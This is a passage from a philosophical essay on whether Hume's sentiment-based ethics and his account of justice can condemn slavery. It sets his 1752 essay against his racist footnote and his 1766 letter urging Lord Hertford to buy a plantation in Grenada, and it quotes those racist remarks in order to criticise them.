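Sayre-McCord argues that Hume did not have an all-knowing observer in mind and was right not to. We adopt the common point of view to settle our conflicts and understand each other, so we need a standard we can apply. We cannot work out how an all-knowing observer would react to everything the planter's character ever led to, and people who disagreed about those effects would almost certainly disagree about the observer's reaction too. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume asks us only to consider how someone with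 this type of character tends to affect the people around them. Sayre-McCord compares this standard to our standard for colours, which might well change if we evolved to see ultraviolet light.

An ideal observer could not overlook the people on the plantation, but a human spectator responds only to those she sympathises with. Sayre-McCord admits that someone who thinks all pleasure and pain matter will find Hume's standard too narrow. He replies on Hume's behalf that such a critic has to explain why we should care about anyone with whom we cannot sympathise. This reply is uncomfortable in the case of slavery, because if enslaved people had been beyond everyone else's sympathy, Hume's standard would have given nobody a reason to count them. A Humean has to say that they were never beyond it, because all human beings are sufficiently alike.

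### Judging a plantation owner

Suppose a woman in Edinburgh today reads the planter's letters. He works people to exhaustion, whips them when they are slow, and sells their children when he needs money. His severity has made his family rich. He also writes tenderly to a daughter at school in Bath, and the reader finds herself rather liking him.

On Hume's account, someone judging a slaveholder begins by looking for a lasting trait. One flogging might have been an outburst, but years of them show that he is a severe man. She then sets her own position aside, so her verdict should not depend on whether she lives in a house his money built or is descended from someone he sold.

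Next she asks whom his severity affects. His wife and children gain from it, as do his creditors and the merchant in Bristol who sells his sugar. But he deals every day with the people he enslaves, so they belong to what Hume called the "narrow circle" in which a person moves. The planter's letters don't mention their feelings, so she has to infer them from how he treats these people. When she imagines a mother whose child he has just sold, she feels some of the mother's distress through sympathy.

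The reader can now consider Hume's four sources of approval. The planter's severity is useful to himself and his family, and perhaps agreeable to himself if he enjoys power. It is neither useful nor agreeable to the people he enslaves. Hume gave no formula for combining these considerations, but he clearly expected sympathy with the victims to prevail in a case like this, since he called cruelty the "most detested of all vices". The reader concludes that the planter is cruel, and expects other people to agree. She can also grant that he is hard-working and a devoted father, because Hume judged traits one at a time. Granting this doesn't weaken the charge of cruelty, though some readers will dislike giving him any credit.

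There is some evidence that strangers agree about harm. *A Humean Approach to the Boundaries of Morality* (Collier 2020) describes a study in which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told stories to people in the United States and Brazil. In one story, someone cuts up the national flag to clean a bathroom. Most working-class Brazilians (63 percent) thought this morally wrong even when they saw no victim, while none of the upper-class Americans did. In another story, one child pushes another off a swing. Almost everyone in every group thought this wrong and wanted it stopped and punished. Collier concludes that we can reasonably expect others to share our judgments about harm, though not our judgments about what is disgusting. But the study included only one story about harm, and it didn't test whether people still agree when their income depends on the harm.

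So far the reader has condemned a man, but slavery is an institution, and some slave owners are gentle. Hume's account of justice offers a way to judge the institution too. A single court ruling may do harm, as when a judge takes money from a poor man and gives it to a rich one. Hume thought we approve of such rulings because the whole system of law is useful and we sympathise with the people it benefits. If sympathy can make us approve of a system, it can make us disapprove of one too. In the second *Enquiry*, Hume wrote of comparing a beneficial "character or system of conduct" with a pernicious one. A Humean can therefore consider everyone plantation slavery affects and condemn the system, along with the characters of those who knowingly keep it going.

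Someone who follows Hume can explain why a gentle owner doesn't make slavery acceptable. Hume held that a generous man in a dungeon is still virtuous although he can help nobody, because we judge a character by what it tends to do and ignore the accidents that prevent it. By the same reasoning, we can condemn slavery because giving one person unchecked power over another tends to cause suffering, even if a particular owner is kind. Hume was not discussing slavery in these passages, so this argument extends his theory.

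### Where the verdict could go wrong

A second reader might believe that the planter's workers were content, or that Africans felt less pain than Europeans. Sympathy depends on inferring what other people feel, so these false beliefs would leave him with little or nothing to sympathise with. This is an error by Hume's own standard, since he held that we should withdraw a moral sentiment when we find it rests on a false opinion. His theory also gives a reason to doubt such beliefs from the start, because it holds that "the minds of all men are similar in their feelings and operations". His own published remarks about Africans are hard to reconcile with this.

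The planter has his facts right, but he may leave out the people he enslaves. He asks his family, his neighbours and his banker, who all think him an excellent man. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, collects several similar objections to the *Treatise*: a man may show different sides of himself to different people, one trait may affect them in different ways, and the people around him may be biased. But the planter is still mistaken by Hume's standard, which covers everyone who has "any commerce" with him, including the people he enslaves. Sayre-McCord holds that when two spectators consider different circles of people, at least one has failed to take up the common point of view. Taylor, in *Sentiment and Moral Inclusion*, argues that a Humean can criticise the moral feelings of a whole community, so the approval of the planter's neighbours does not settle the matter.

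It is harder to say this about an investor in London who owns a share of the plantation and has never been there. His circle is ordinarily his family and friends. Ben-Moshe proposes that spectators should sympathise with people in all of someone's circles, then compare impressions to correct what each has missed. Hume moved in this direction. Ben-Moshe notes that Hume did not mention a circle when he discussed the common point of view in the second *Enquiry*, where he wrote that he disapproves of barbarous behaviour "in any country or in any age of the world" as soon as someone describes it to him. By this later standard, the investor is also mistaken if he ignores the people whose work earns him money, though how far such humanity protects them is a further question.

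In one note, Hume wrote that when the interests of two countries conflict, we judge a statesman by the good or harm he does to his own, without regard to the harm he does to its "enemies and rivals". By that standard, a British minister who promoted the slave trade might deserve praise if Britain profited. A Humean can reply that the Africans on the ships were not a rival power. Hume also defended this way of judging statesmen partly on the ground that mankind as a whole does better when each person looks after his own community. That defence fails where the claim is false, as it surely was of the slave trade.

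The hardest spectator to answer knows all the facts, leaves nobody out, and decides that the gains outweigh the suffering. Millions of people enjoy sugar in their tea, and sailors, refiners and shopkeepers earn a living from it. Hume often described virtue as what tends to the good of society, which seems to invite this kind of weighing. The narrow circle would exclude the tea drinkers, but a Humean who has widened it to include the investor cannot easily exclude them.

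She might reply that sympathy doesn't work by addition, and that a whipping affects us more than any number of cups of tea. But Hume thought the number of people affected matters. He explained the dullness of some histories by saying that few people were involved and little was at stake for them. Sayre-McCord argues that Hume was not a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, but this doesn't tell us how a spectator should weigh one person's pain against another's pleasure.

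A better reply draws on Hume's account of why we approve of law and property. Hume wrote that the whole scheme is advantageous "to the society and to every individual". Plantation slavery plainly does not benefit the enslaved, so if we should approve only of schemes that benefit everyone in them, no gain to others can justify it. Hume, however, was explaining why people set up the rules of justice, and he didn't say that every scheme must meet this condition. A Humean has a good reason to add it, because someone who praises a system from the common point of view expects all his listeners to agree, including those who only lose by it. Without this condition, a spectator who approves of slavery for its total benefits makes no mistake by Hume's standard unless he has his facts wrong.

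Even someone who reaches the right verdict may not feel it strongly. The reader in Edinburgh may like the planter's letters too much to be as angry with him as she is with a rude neighbour. But Hume allowed us to correct our language without correcting our feelings, so she can still sincerely call him cruel, because she knows how she would feel if she had lived among the people he enslaved. Collier cites evidence that people do override their feelings in this way. Many participants in studies by Yoel Inbar and his colleagues reacted negatively to gay couples kissing in public, but did not let this decide their considered moral judgments.

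The planter can correct his language too. He might admit that his severity is a vice, yet feel almost nothing and carry on as before. Hume thought that sympathy often makes us disapprove of something without making us willing to give anything up. He observed that a badly designed house may displease us on its owner's behalf, and yet we may "refuse to give a shilling towards the rebuilding of it".

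## What did Hume say and do about slavery?

Hume disapproved of slavery but seems to have sacrificed very little for that view. In 1752 he published a fierce attack on slavery, and in 1766 he urged his patron, Lord Hertford, to buy a slave plantation in Grenada. How he managed to do both is relevant to whether a Humean can coherently condemn slavery.

### The essay of 1752

Hume's longest discussion of slavery is in *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations*, an essay on whether the ancient world had more people than the modern one. Many of his contemporaries thought it had. Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, had suggested that the earth now held less than a fiftieth of the people who lived in Julius Caesar's time. Hume thought the question mattered because a much larger ancient population would suggest that the ancients had lived better. Almost everyone who can support a family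 has one, he argued, so we should expect the most people where there is the most happiness and virtue and the wisest institutions.

Hume thought the chief difference between ancient and modern households was slavery, which most of Europe had given up centuries before. Some admirers of the ancients regretted its abolition. They called obedience to a king slavery, yet would gladly have reduced most of mankind to "real slavery". Hume answered that people had more liberty under the most arbitrary government in modern Europe than they ever had in antiquity.

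Hume argued that subjection is more oppressive the closer the master is. The prince of a single city oppresses his subjects more than a great monarch does, because he is near enough to watch them. A slave's master is nearer still. He can inspect and control whatever the slave does, and the slave can constantly compare his own subjection with the master's freedom. Hume concluded that domestic slavery, by which he meant the ownership of people by private masters, is "more cruel and oppressive than any civil subjection whatsoever".

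He then considered how owning people affects the owner. Masters in the American colonies had grown used, from infancy, to exercising great authority over their "fellow-creatures". Hume thought their lack of humanity alone was enough "to disgust us with that unbounded dominion". He also blamed slavery for the barbarous manners of the ancients, since every Roman of rank grew up as a "petty tyrant" among people who flattered and obeyed him. A Humean can therefore argue that a planter's failure to disapprove of slavery in 1750 is poor evidence in its favour, because a lifetime of mastery would tend to produce that failure whether or not slavery was wrong.

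Most of Hume's examples of cruelty were Roman. Owners left old and sick slaves to starve on an island in the Tiber. The emperor Claudius freed any who recovered, and forbade owners to kill slaves merely for being old or ill. The elder Cato, a statesman later Romans admired for his strict morals, sold his worn-out slaves for whatever they would fetch. Landowners all over Italy made slaves work in chains in dungeons, which one writer on farming advised them to build underground. Some householders chained a slave at the front door as a porter, and Hume asked whether they could have greeted their friends with such a sight if they had not "shaken off all sense of compassion". Courts took evidence from slaves by torture. When a slave murdered a nobleman who kept 400 slaves under one roof, the authorities executed them all.

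Hume was especially struck by a story from the Roman philosopher Seneca about a man who turned day into night. His neighbours heard whips at about the third hour of the night, as he punished his servants. Seneca was complaining about the disorderly hours, and the whipping did not surprise him. In a footnote on the gladiatorial shows, Hume wrote that a humane person is almost tempted to share Caligula's wish that the Roman people had only one neck, so that a single blow could end "such a race of monsters".

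He turned to population only after this. Those who thought slavery had made the ancient world populous argued that a slave owner profits from his slaves' children, and so has the same reason to breed people as to breed cattle. Hume called the comparison "shocking" but used it to argue for the opposite conclusion. Few people rear cattle near a great city, where food and labour are expensive, because it is cheaper to buy grown animals from poorer regions. In the same way, rearing a child in London until he could work would cost far more than buying one of the same age from Scotland or Ireland. Slave owners in rich places would therefore prevent births and keep buying slaves, which would drain the poorer provinces of people without filling the richer ones.

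Hume found some support for this in ancient authors. Slaves arrived in Italy in large numbers from Syria, Thrace and Egypt, yet its population did not grow. The orator Demosthenes gave an exact account of his father's estate, which included 32 sword-cutlers and 20 cabinet-makers, and listed no wives or children for them. His modern evidence came from the West Indies, where people reckoned that a stock of slaves shrank by five percent a year unless the owner bought more. At that rate, a planter who bought nobody would lose half his workers in about fourteen years.

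In the same footnote Hume also argued that slavery is unprofitable. A master has to feed and clothe a slave, and he does no more for a servant, so the price of buying the slave is a loss. Hume added that the fear of punishment never draws as much work from a slave as the fear of dismissal draws from a free man. But he limited his argument to places where "hired servants can be procured", and planters in the sugar islands would probably have replied that few free people wanted to cut cane. If this had been his only argument against slavery, it would have failed wherever slavery made money.

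Hume would have counted the misery of slaves against slavery even if he had been wrong about its effects on profit and population. In another note he argued that if slavery did increase the population, it would be an exception to the rule that a populous society is a happy one, because a master might make his slaves "very unhappy" and still take care to increase their number. He concluded that slavery is "disadvantageous both to the happiness and populousness of mankind".

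### Disgust and eternal laws

When Hume wrote that the behaviour of slave owners would "disgust us", he wrote as his moral theory would lead us to expect, as someone who has taken up the common point of view and expects his readers to share his feelings. His next paragraph is more surprising. He observed that a bad modern master cannot easily find a good servant, nor a bad servant a good master, so the two keep each other in check, "suitably to the inviolable and eternal laws of reason and equity".

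This sounds like Samuel Clarke, the rationalist whose immutable measures of right and wrong Hume had attacked in the *Treatise*. A reader might suspect that Hume found feeling too weak a basis for condemning a serious wrong and borrowed a stronger basis from his opponents.

Most of the phrase can be reconciled with his theory. "Equity" was one of his words for justice. He thought that people had invented the rules of justice, but he was willing to call them laws of nature, because human beings cannot live together without them. As for "reason", he held that we often mistake calm feelings for reason because they disturb the mind so little. "Eternal" is harder to reconcile. Taken literally, it implies that these laws would hold whatever human beings were like, which Hume could not have accepted. He could mean only that they will hold for as long as people have roughly the needs and feelings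 they have now.

His argument also depends little on the phrase. He was describing hired servants, and he only implied that ancient slavery broke these laws. He had already condemned slavery for oppressing the slave and corrupting the master, and neither reason depends on an eternal law. The phrase is probably a flourish. Hume thought his discovery about the source of morality made little difference to practice, so he had no reason to avoid the solemn language that other people used.

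### The slavery of his own day

The essay's weakness is that it is almost entirely about the ancient world. Ince, in *Between Commerce and Empire*, counts two references to colonial slavery, the remark about American masters and the footnote about the West Indies. He argues that Hume was avoiding the subject. Hume believed that commerce made people more polite, sociable and humane, and plantation slavery did not fit this belief because it was both commercial and, by his own standards, barbarous. According to Ince, Hume dealt with this by treating slavery as a moral and political evil of ancient, feudal and Asian societies and keeping it separate from the history of trade.

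Ince does not accuse Hume of duplicity. He thinks any eighteenth-century admirer of commerce who looked closely at where the new wealth came from would have faced the same difficulty. But Adam Smith faced it more openly, as Ince shows by comparing how the two men made a similar argument. Hume held that free states oppress their provinces more than absolute monarchies do, and his modern examples were Ireland and Corsica. Smith made nearly the same point in *The Wealth of Nations*, but his example was slavery in the West Indies. He thought French planters managed their slaves better than English ones because a French magistrate could intervene to protect a slave, while in the English colonies the slave's owner sat in the assembly or voted for its members. Smith also told his students that slaves suffer more as a society grows richer and freer.

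Ince is less convincing about the sentence on the American colonies. He reads it as a reassurance that slavery there was limited and would not spread. But Hume was saying that nobody who looked at the colonies could want more slavery, and he went on to explain why its effect on the masters was disgusting. Ince could make more of the word "remains", which Hume used for slavery in the colonies as if it were left over from an earlier age, when in fact it was a growing modern business. Hume lived 24 years after publishing the essay and made only slight changes to it. Ince thinks it is still an open question whether Hume wanted colonial slavery abolished.

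Charette (2024), in *David Hume and the Politics of Slavery*, argues instead that Hume's target was republicans, who prized self-governing states and often looked to Rome as a model. Hume was among the first to notice that some of them demanded political liberty while excusing personal slavery. He had real opponents. James Beattie, a professor of moral philosophy in Aberdeen, wrote in 1778 of meeting a man "of some rank and learning" who thought that the lower orders in Britain ought to be slaves again, bought and sold with the land. Doris (2009), in *An Abolitionist too late*, identifies the man as Lord Monboddo.

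Charette also reports that abolitionists who abhorred Hume's racism still used his argument, because they read it as a comment on the modern colonies. The editor of Econlib's *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations* thinks Hume anticipated the arguments of many later opponents of slavery in Britain and America. This doesn't refute Ince, since Hume may still have attacked Roman slavery because he was tired of hearing Rome praised, and said little about sugar because he admired commerce. But his readers evidently found it easy to apply his reasons to the colonies, because those reasons concern one person's power over another, which isn't particular to Rome.

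### The footnote on race

The abolitionists were right to abhor what Hume wrote about Africans. In the 1750s he added a footnote to his 1748 essay "Of National Characters". The final version of the footnote begins: "I am apt to suspect the negroes to be naturally inferior to the whites." According to the website *Theories of Race*, the earlier version extended this suspicion to "all the other species of men", of which Hume thought there were four or five.

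Hume claimed that there had scarcely ever been a civilised black nation, or a black individual eminent in action or thought. He wrote that none of the black slaves all over Europe had shown any sign of ingenuity, whereas poor and uneducated white people sometimes distinguished themselves. He inferred that nature had made "an original distinction between these breeds of men". He had heard of a learned black man in Jamaica, but guessed that people admired him as they would a parrot that can say a few words.

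Hume's reasoning in the footnote is poor by his own standards. He opened the essay by criticising "the vulgar" for deciding that a nation is cowardly or ignorant and then allowing no exceptions, but in the footnote he explained away an exception himself. He also wrote in the essay that "poverty and hard labour debase the minds of the common people" and make them unfit for science, which would easily explain why he had heard of so few scholars among slaves.

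In *Hume's Cultural Bigotry*, Qu (2025) argues that the footnote breaks two of Hume's own principles for reasoning from experience. It is a case of what Hume called unphilosophical probability, which includes prejudices formed by careless generalisation. Hume also ignored simplicity by proposing a special natural cause when ordinary ones were available. Qu finds bigotry in the main text as well, where Hume wrote that the Jews of Europe were noted for fraud and the modern Greeks for deceit and cowardice. Hume explained these supposed traits by the customs people pick up from one another. Qu regards this as bad reasoning too, but not as the same departure from Hume's principles.

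In the 1752 essay, Hume writes that there is "no universal difference discernible in the human species". He was comparing historical periods, not peoples, and denying that human beings had been stronger or cleverer when the world was young. The line therefore neither contradicts the footnote nor makes up for it, though some readers have set it against the footnote. Ince treats it as a general principle about human variety, and *Theories of Race* treats it as a sign that Hume believed in the unity of mankind.

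The footnote is hard to dismiss as a lapse. Gill (2023), in *Of Racist Philosophers and Ravens*, points out that Hume added it when he was trying to improve the essay, reprinted it in several editions, and then reworded its opening for the 1777 edition, published the year after his death. In the main text he also claimed that black people would sell their children, wives and mistresses "for a cask of brandy". By contrast, Gill notes, Francis Hutcheson, a Glasgow philosopher and one of Hume's closest predecessors in moral theory, condemned racism against black people in the 1740s.

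In 1770 Beattie attacked Hume's philosophy in the *Essay on Truth*, where he also criticized Hume's racial views and wrote briefly but strongly against slavery. Hume almost certainly knew of the book, which went through four more editions by 1776 and earned Beattie an honorary doctorate from Oxford and a pension from the king. Hume's only concession in the final version of the footnote was to confine his suspicion to black people.

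Beattie also found it hard to speak out. In 1778, according to Doris, he wrote a full essay arguing that slavery, especially that of Africans, was unlawful, and then suppressed it. He told his friend Elizabeth Montagu that it would "rather create enemies to the author, than promote justice and benevolence". Ten years later, campaigners against the slave trade asked for his help, but he did not publish his detailed case against slavery until 1793.

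Defenders of slavery found Hume's footnote useful. Edward Long, a former planter in Jamaica, cited Hume's low opinion of Africans in his *History of Jamaica* (1774). Hume had not concluded that slavery was justified, and that conclusion does not follow from the footnote. Even if one group of people were worse at science than another, that would give nobody a right to own them. On Hume's account, we condemn a cruel master because we sympathise with the people he hurts, and their suffering does not depend on their intellectual ability.

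### The plantation in Grenada

Scholars did not know of the letter about Grenada until Felix Waldmann published it in *Further Letters of David Hume* (2014). Hume wrote it in March 1766 to encourage Lord Hertford to buy a plantation there. In an article for *The Scotsman*, Waldmann calls it the only surviving evidence of Hume's involvement in the slave trade. *David Hume and slavery*, a page from IASH, a humanities institute at the University of Edinburgh, quotes the article.

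Waldmann rejects as absurd the excuse that a man of Hume's time could not criticise slavery without offending convention. Hume had spent his life offending convention. By 1766 he was rich enough not to need any part in the scheme, and he knew that friends and correspondents had denounced slavery in their books. Waldmann concludes that anyone as intelligent as Hume "would recognise the enormity of slavery", and that Hume tried to profit from it anyway.

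Hume's essay makes the letter look worse. Fourteen years before the letter, he had reported that West Indian planters had to keep buying enslaved people because the enslaved population did not sustain itself. He had also described how the habit of being a master destroys a person's humanity. In the letter, he nevertheless recommended to a friend both buying enslaved people and being their master.

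In the same year Hume wrote to the Comtesse de Boufflers, a French noblewoman, about William Ansah Sessarakoo. Hanley recounts in *The Royal Slave* that Sessarakoo was the son of a powerful slave trader on the Gold Coast. The captain of a British ship tricked him and sold him into slavery in Barbados. He regained his freedom, came to Britain in 1748 and was briefly famous there before he went home in 1750. Hume based his account on a letter from a British official, John Roberts, but left out some details, added others, and wrote with obvious contempt for Africans, so the footnote was evidently not an isolated remark.

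### Which charges the evidence supports

These facts alone don't show that Hume's moral theory is unable to condemn slavery. He may have betrayed his principles, or been a racist, even if his theory can condemn it, and each of these three charges needs its own evidence.

The Grenada letter is strong evidence that Hume was inconsistent, since he publicly condemned a practice and then privately helped someone take part in it. His theory can explain this, because he thought that our sympathy with strangers is faint beside our concern for a friend's interests. But the explanation doesn't excuse him. A spectator judging the purchase from the common point of view would have to consider the people on the plantation, so Hume's own standard counts against his advice to Hertford. That advice doesn't show that his condemnation of slavery was empty, just as breaking a promise doesn't show that promises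 are worthless.

The charge of prejudice rests on the footnote, the remark about brandy, the letter to Boufflers, and Hume's decision to keep the footnote after Beattie had attacked it. Bailey (2024), in *Hume on Race and Slavery*, gives a more favourable account of Hume's thought as a whole. He argues that Hume mostly stressed the psychological similarities among all healthy human beings, whatever their sex or supposed race, and that this sense of common humanity led him to criticise slavery. On Bailey's reading, Hume condemned slavery as something that "cannot be reconciled with any legitimate set of moral sentiments".

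Hume's 1752 essay fits this reading, since it calls slaves "fellow-creatures" and an "unhappy part" of the Roman masters' own species. Bailey is right that Hume's theory gives no support to his racism, but his account of Hume himself is too generous. Hume thought that nature had made an original distinction between black and white people, so he did not keep our common humanity steadily in mind, even if his philosophy required him to.

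Whether the theory itself is defective depends partly on whether it relies on the prejudice. Gill argues that we can separate past philosophers' worthwhile ideas from their racist views. We can test this in Hume's case by removing the footnote, which would not require changing anything he wrote about sympathy or about correcting our feelings for distance. If anything, these parts of his theory become easier to apply without it, because they assume that we can recognise other people's feelings as like our own.

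A critic could reply that Hume's method for correcting our feelings cannot be much good if he failed to correct his own. The objection has some force, because the sympathy that gives a nation its common temperament also spreads vices, as Qu explains, so a person surrounded by contemptuous people is likely to pick up their contempt. But a philosopher's theory seems to have been a poor guide to whether he would speak out against slavery. Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason, also held racist views. Beattie had no doubts about the reality of moral truth, yet he put his essay away in a drawer. Hutcheson, who like Hume traced moral judgment to feeling, had argued that it was unreasonable to divide humanity into masters and slaves.

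Hume's life therefore tells us little about whether his theory is defective. That depends on what the theory implies. The most worrying part is his account of justice, where he wrote that we would owe no justice, strictly speaking, to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

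## Does Hume's account of justice leave the enslaved without rights?

Hume considers kindness a natural virtue. A father needs no rule to make him sit up with a sick child, and each kind act does some good by itself. Justice is an artificial virtue. It consists in keeping rules that people have worked out for their common advantage, and without such rules nobody can be just or unjust. Rights come from the same rules. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, quotes Hume's claim in the *Treatise* that there cannot naturally be "any such thing as a fix'd right or property" until people restrain themselves by a convention. An enslaved woman therefore cannot appeal to a right that existed before any society's rules, and the society around her counts her as property.

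### When justice is useful

In the second *Enquiry*, Hume argued that we value justice only because it is useful to the public. He tried to show this by imagining conditions that would make it useless. If nature gave us everything we could want, we would have no reason to divide things into mine and yours, just as we don't divide up the air now. If everyone cared about everyone else as much as about himself, we would not need fences either. At the other extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will keep them alive, and a good man who falls among ruffians may seize any sword he can find, whoever owns it. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. We favour ourselves and our friends, and nature gives us little without work, so rules of property benefit us.

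Nearly all these examples are about possessions. *Hume's Peculiar Definition of Justice* reports that Hume's contemporaries and recent scholars have severely criticised him for defining justice so narrowly. The definition fits slavery particularly badly. In the *Treatise*, Hume left the advantages of the body out of his account of why we need justice, because he thought other people can take them from us but gain nothing by it. But a planter gains a great deal by taking the use of another person's body.

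Limongi points out that Hume thought justice covered more than property. He regarded rights such as the right to life as later additions, which develop in political societies that protect people from violence. But these additions help only the people a society already counts as members.

### Creatures who cannot resist

Hume then added a case that he had not discussed in the *Treatise*. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". By resentment he meant the passion that makes an injured person want the offender punished. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us at all, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. Our dealings with them would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile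 obedience on the other", rather than a society, which requires some equality. As in the case of abundance, he thought the rules would be useless, because our power over these creatures could never cause us any trouble that limiting it would prevent.

He then considered three real cases. He thought our relation to animals was "plainly" like this. The "great superiority of civilized Europeans above barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward the native peoples of America as toward animals, and Europeans had thrown off all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity", in dealing with them. In many nations men had reduced women to a similar slavery and allowed them no property. Hume called this a "severe tyranny", but thought that women could usually break it through charm and tact and share the rights of society.

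The passage ends by describing how justice grows. Creatures who could each live and reproduce alone would have no use for it. Human beings are born into families, which need some rules, and the rules spread when several families form a society. When different societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage, "the boundaries of justice still grow larger".

Hume did not mention enslaved Africans here, but the passage worries his readers because absolute command and servile obedience fairly describe what a planter wants. The objection has four steps.

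1. People have rights only under rules of justice, and those rules bind us only where they are useful.
2. They are useless towards anyone who cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment.
3. Where a master's domination is complete, the people he owns can do neither.
4. So they have no rights against him, and he does them no injustice.

On this account, a master may still be cruel, but if he feeds his slaves well and never whips them, he seems to do nothing wrong. His critic wants to say that he wrongs even the slaves he treats well. The account also has the perverse implication that a master who has crushed all resistance is guilty of less injustice than one who still fears his slaves.

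According to Limongi, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds the same difficulty in the whole social contract tradition from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls, because it treats justice as an agreement among rough equals. Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, suggests reading Hume's conditions as an account of when moral restraints actually work. Read this way, the conditions explain a good deal, including why victors enslaved the people they defeated and why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia. But we can understand why nobody stopped the settlers without knowing whether they acted unjustly.

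Step 2 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, notes that Hume's creatures can obey, possess things and resent their position, and lack only the power to change it. Hume seems to have assumed that a convention covers only those who helped make it. But children have rights under laws they had no part in making. Baier thinks we should charitably take Hume to mean only that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them.

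She also thinks he was chiefly concerned with women. The *Treatise* had described special duties of chastity that society imposes on them, so it was natural to ask afterwards whether women had been party to the rules. On this reading, Hume was describing a danger, not telling the strong what they were entitled to do.

### Were enslaved people so powerless?

Step 3 was false of the West Indies. Adam Smith, Hume's friend, told his students that the large number of slaves there kept their masters "in continuall dread of them". *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett 2025) discusses this remark in detail. Garrett also describes Alexander Campbell, a Scot who bought two plantations and three hundred slaves in Grenada in 1763, three years before Hume urged Lord Hertford to buy a plantation on the same island. By 1790 Campbell owned more than a thousand people. He died in 1795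 in the Fédon Revolution, an uprising of enslaved people and free black people.

Hume wrote that "no inconvenience ever results" from power over creatures who cannot resist. Campbell's power over his slaves plainly did not fit that description. The Romans also would not have executed all 400 slaves of a murdered nobleman if they had thought slaves incapable of resistance.

How much this proves depends on what Hume meant by resistance. Animals resist by biting and running away, but the philosopher Arthur Kuflik suggests that Hume meant effective resistance, as Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Many enslaved people could not have resisted effectively. A child whom a captain had brought to Bristol as a household servant, for example, could do nothing that her owner needed to fear.

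Zagorac also mentions two scholars who would still place this child under the protection of justice. Simon Hope thinks that Hume, by writing of a separate "species", ruled out so great an imbalance between human beings. Jacqueline Taylor thinks that human beings can make their resentment felt, except in extreme cases.

Hume's discussion of a different question gives another reason to lean towards Hope's reading. He considered a rule giving the most property to the most virtuous people. He thought an infinitely wise ruler might well adopt it, but that it would be disastrous among human beings, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates his own. A rule that released us from justice towards anyone too weak to resist would have the same fault, since the strong would decide who was too weak.

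Hume's sentence about America suggests that he saw this danger. Scholars disagree about how to read it, and Qu lists several of them. Andrew Valls argues that "tempted us to imagine" marks the Europeans' attitude as a mistake. Others worry that Hume was calling the native peoples inferior. Both sides seem to be right because, as Limongi observes, Hume stated the "great superiority" of Europeans in his own voice but presented the comparison with animals only as something Europeans had imagined. She adds that by throwing off humanity the Europeans behaved like the barbarians in the story.

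But Hume thought the mistake was to overestimate European superiority. He did not withdraw the principle that complete superiority would remove the obligations of justice. And because he suspected that Africans were naturally inferior to white people, we cannot be sure how similar he would have considered them to the imaginary creatures.

Even if every enslaved person in 1750 was strong enough to count, Hume's account still seems to make the injustice depend on the wrong thing. When a planter sells a woman's child, he wrongs her by what he does to her and the child, whether or not her cousins might burn the cane. If planters on two islands sold children in the same way, but the militia on one island had made revolt impossible, few people would say that the sales were unjust only on the other. Rebels also rebel because they believe their masters have already wronged them, and their power to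 rebel can hardly make that belief true.

### Is humanity enough?

Hume could reply that humanity, our concern for the good of others, forbids cruelty to the powerless whether or not they have rights. Zagorac argues that this protection is too weak, because we can feel humanity towards anyone but seldom act on it outside our own circle. Even inside the circle, acting on it is largely optional. Hume counted some kind acts as duties, such as a father's care for his children, but in general we merely admire generous people more than others.

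Zagorac also objects that gentle treatment leaves the inequality in place without requiring the stronger party to give up anything important, and that the stronger party decides what is good for the weaker. She borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The people understand the danger but refuse to leave, and the travellers move them by force, convinced that they are doing good.

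Her complaints about motives seem less serious, because people are no more likely to be moved by rights than by humanity. A planter who ignores his slaves' suffering can ignore their rights too. Her complaints about what humanity requires are harder to answer. As Garrett notes, apologists for slavery described it as a service that kind masters performed for childlike people. Someone with gentle feelings might hold that view.

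A Humean has more to say about kind masters than Zagorac allows. In his 1752 essay Hume condemned "unbounded dominion" because it oppresses the slave and corrupts the master, so a Humean can object on grounds of humanity to the power as well as to its abuse. But a slave who can rely only on his master's humanity can only ask for his freedom and receive it as a gift. If he had a right to it, he could demand it, and a master who freed him would only be giving him what was already his.

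### Can the circle grow?

Limongi reads the whole passage as an account of how the boundaries of justice widen. She stresses that the women in Hume's example won their place in society and were not granted it by men. Elsewhere Hume told a story about Scythian women who chained and blinded their drunken husbands to be free of their rule. He called this barbarous, but put much of the blame on men for abusing their authority.

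Limongi thinks ties of feeling do most to change the boundaries of justice. Creatures who live among us pass their feelings to us by sympathy, so they always have some ability to make us feel their resentment. She suggests that even animals, who cannot make or enforce rules, might gain rights as people become more sensitive to their suffering.

Plantations are a hard case for this hopeful account. Planters lived among enslaved people for decades, and Hume thought that growing up as a master destroyed a person's humanity. Sharing someone's resentment is also different from having to fear what she might do about it, and Hume seems to have meant the latter by the "effects" of resentment.

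An account of how justice expands also does not show that it was too narrow before. If rights exist only by convention, people outside the convention have none until those inside admit them. A Humean can still criticise the convention. Limongi reports that Kuflik and Hope think readers misunderstand the passage if they take Hume's rules to rest only on self-interest, since we approve of the rules because they serve the public.

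From the common point of view, that public includes the enslaved, so a Humean can condemn the system. But on this basis she can say only that enslaved people ought to have had rights, whereas an abolitionist wants to say that they had rights and that the planters violated them.

### Rights that rest on a spectator's feeling

Other philosophers who based morality on feeling did say this. Francis Hutcheson held that we have a moral sense, an inborn capacity to feel approval and disapproval. In *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (1725), he used it to explain what a right is and why we cannot give some rights away. *A System of Moral Philosophy*, which his son published in 1755, bases a full system of natural rights on the moral sense and attacks slavery and colonialism. Its argument against slavery was reprinted in colonial Philadelphia, which gave academic weight to the anti-slavery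 movement.

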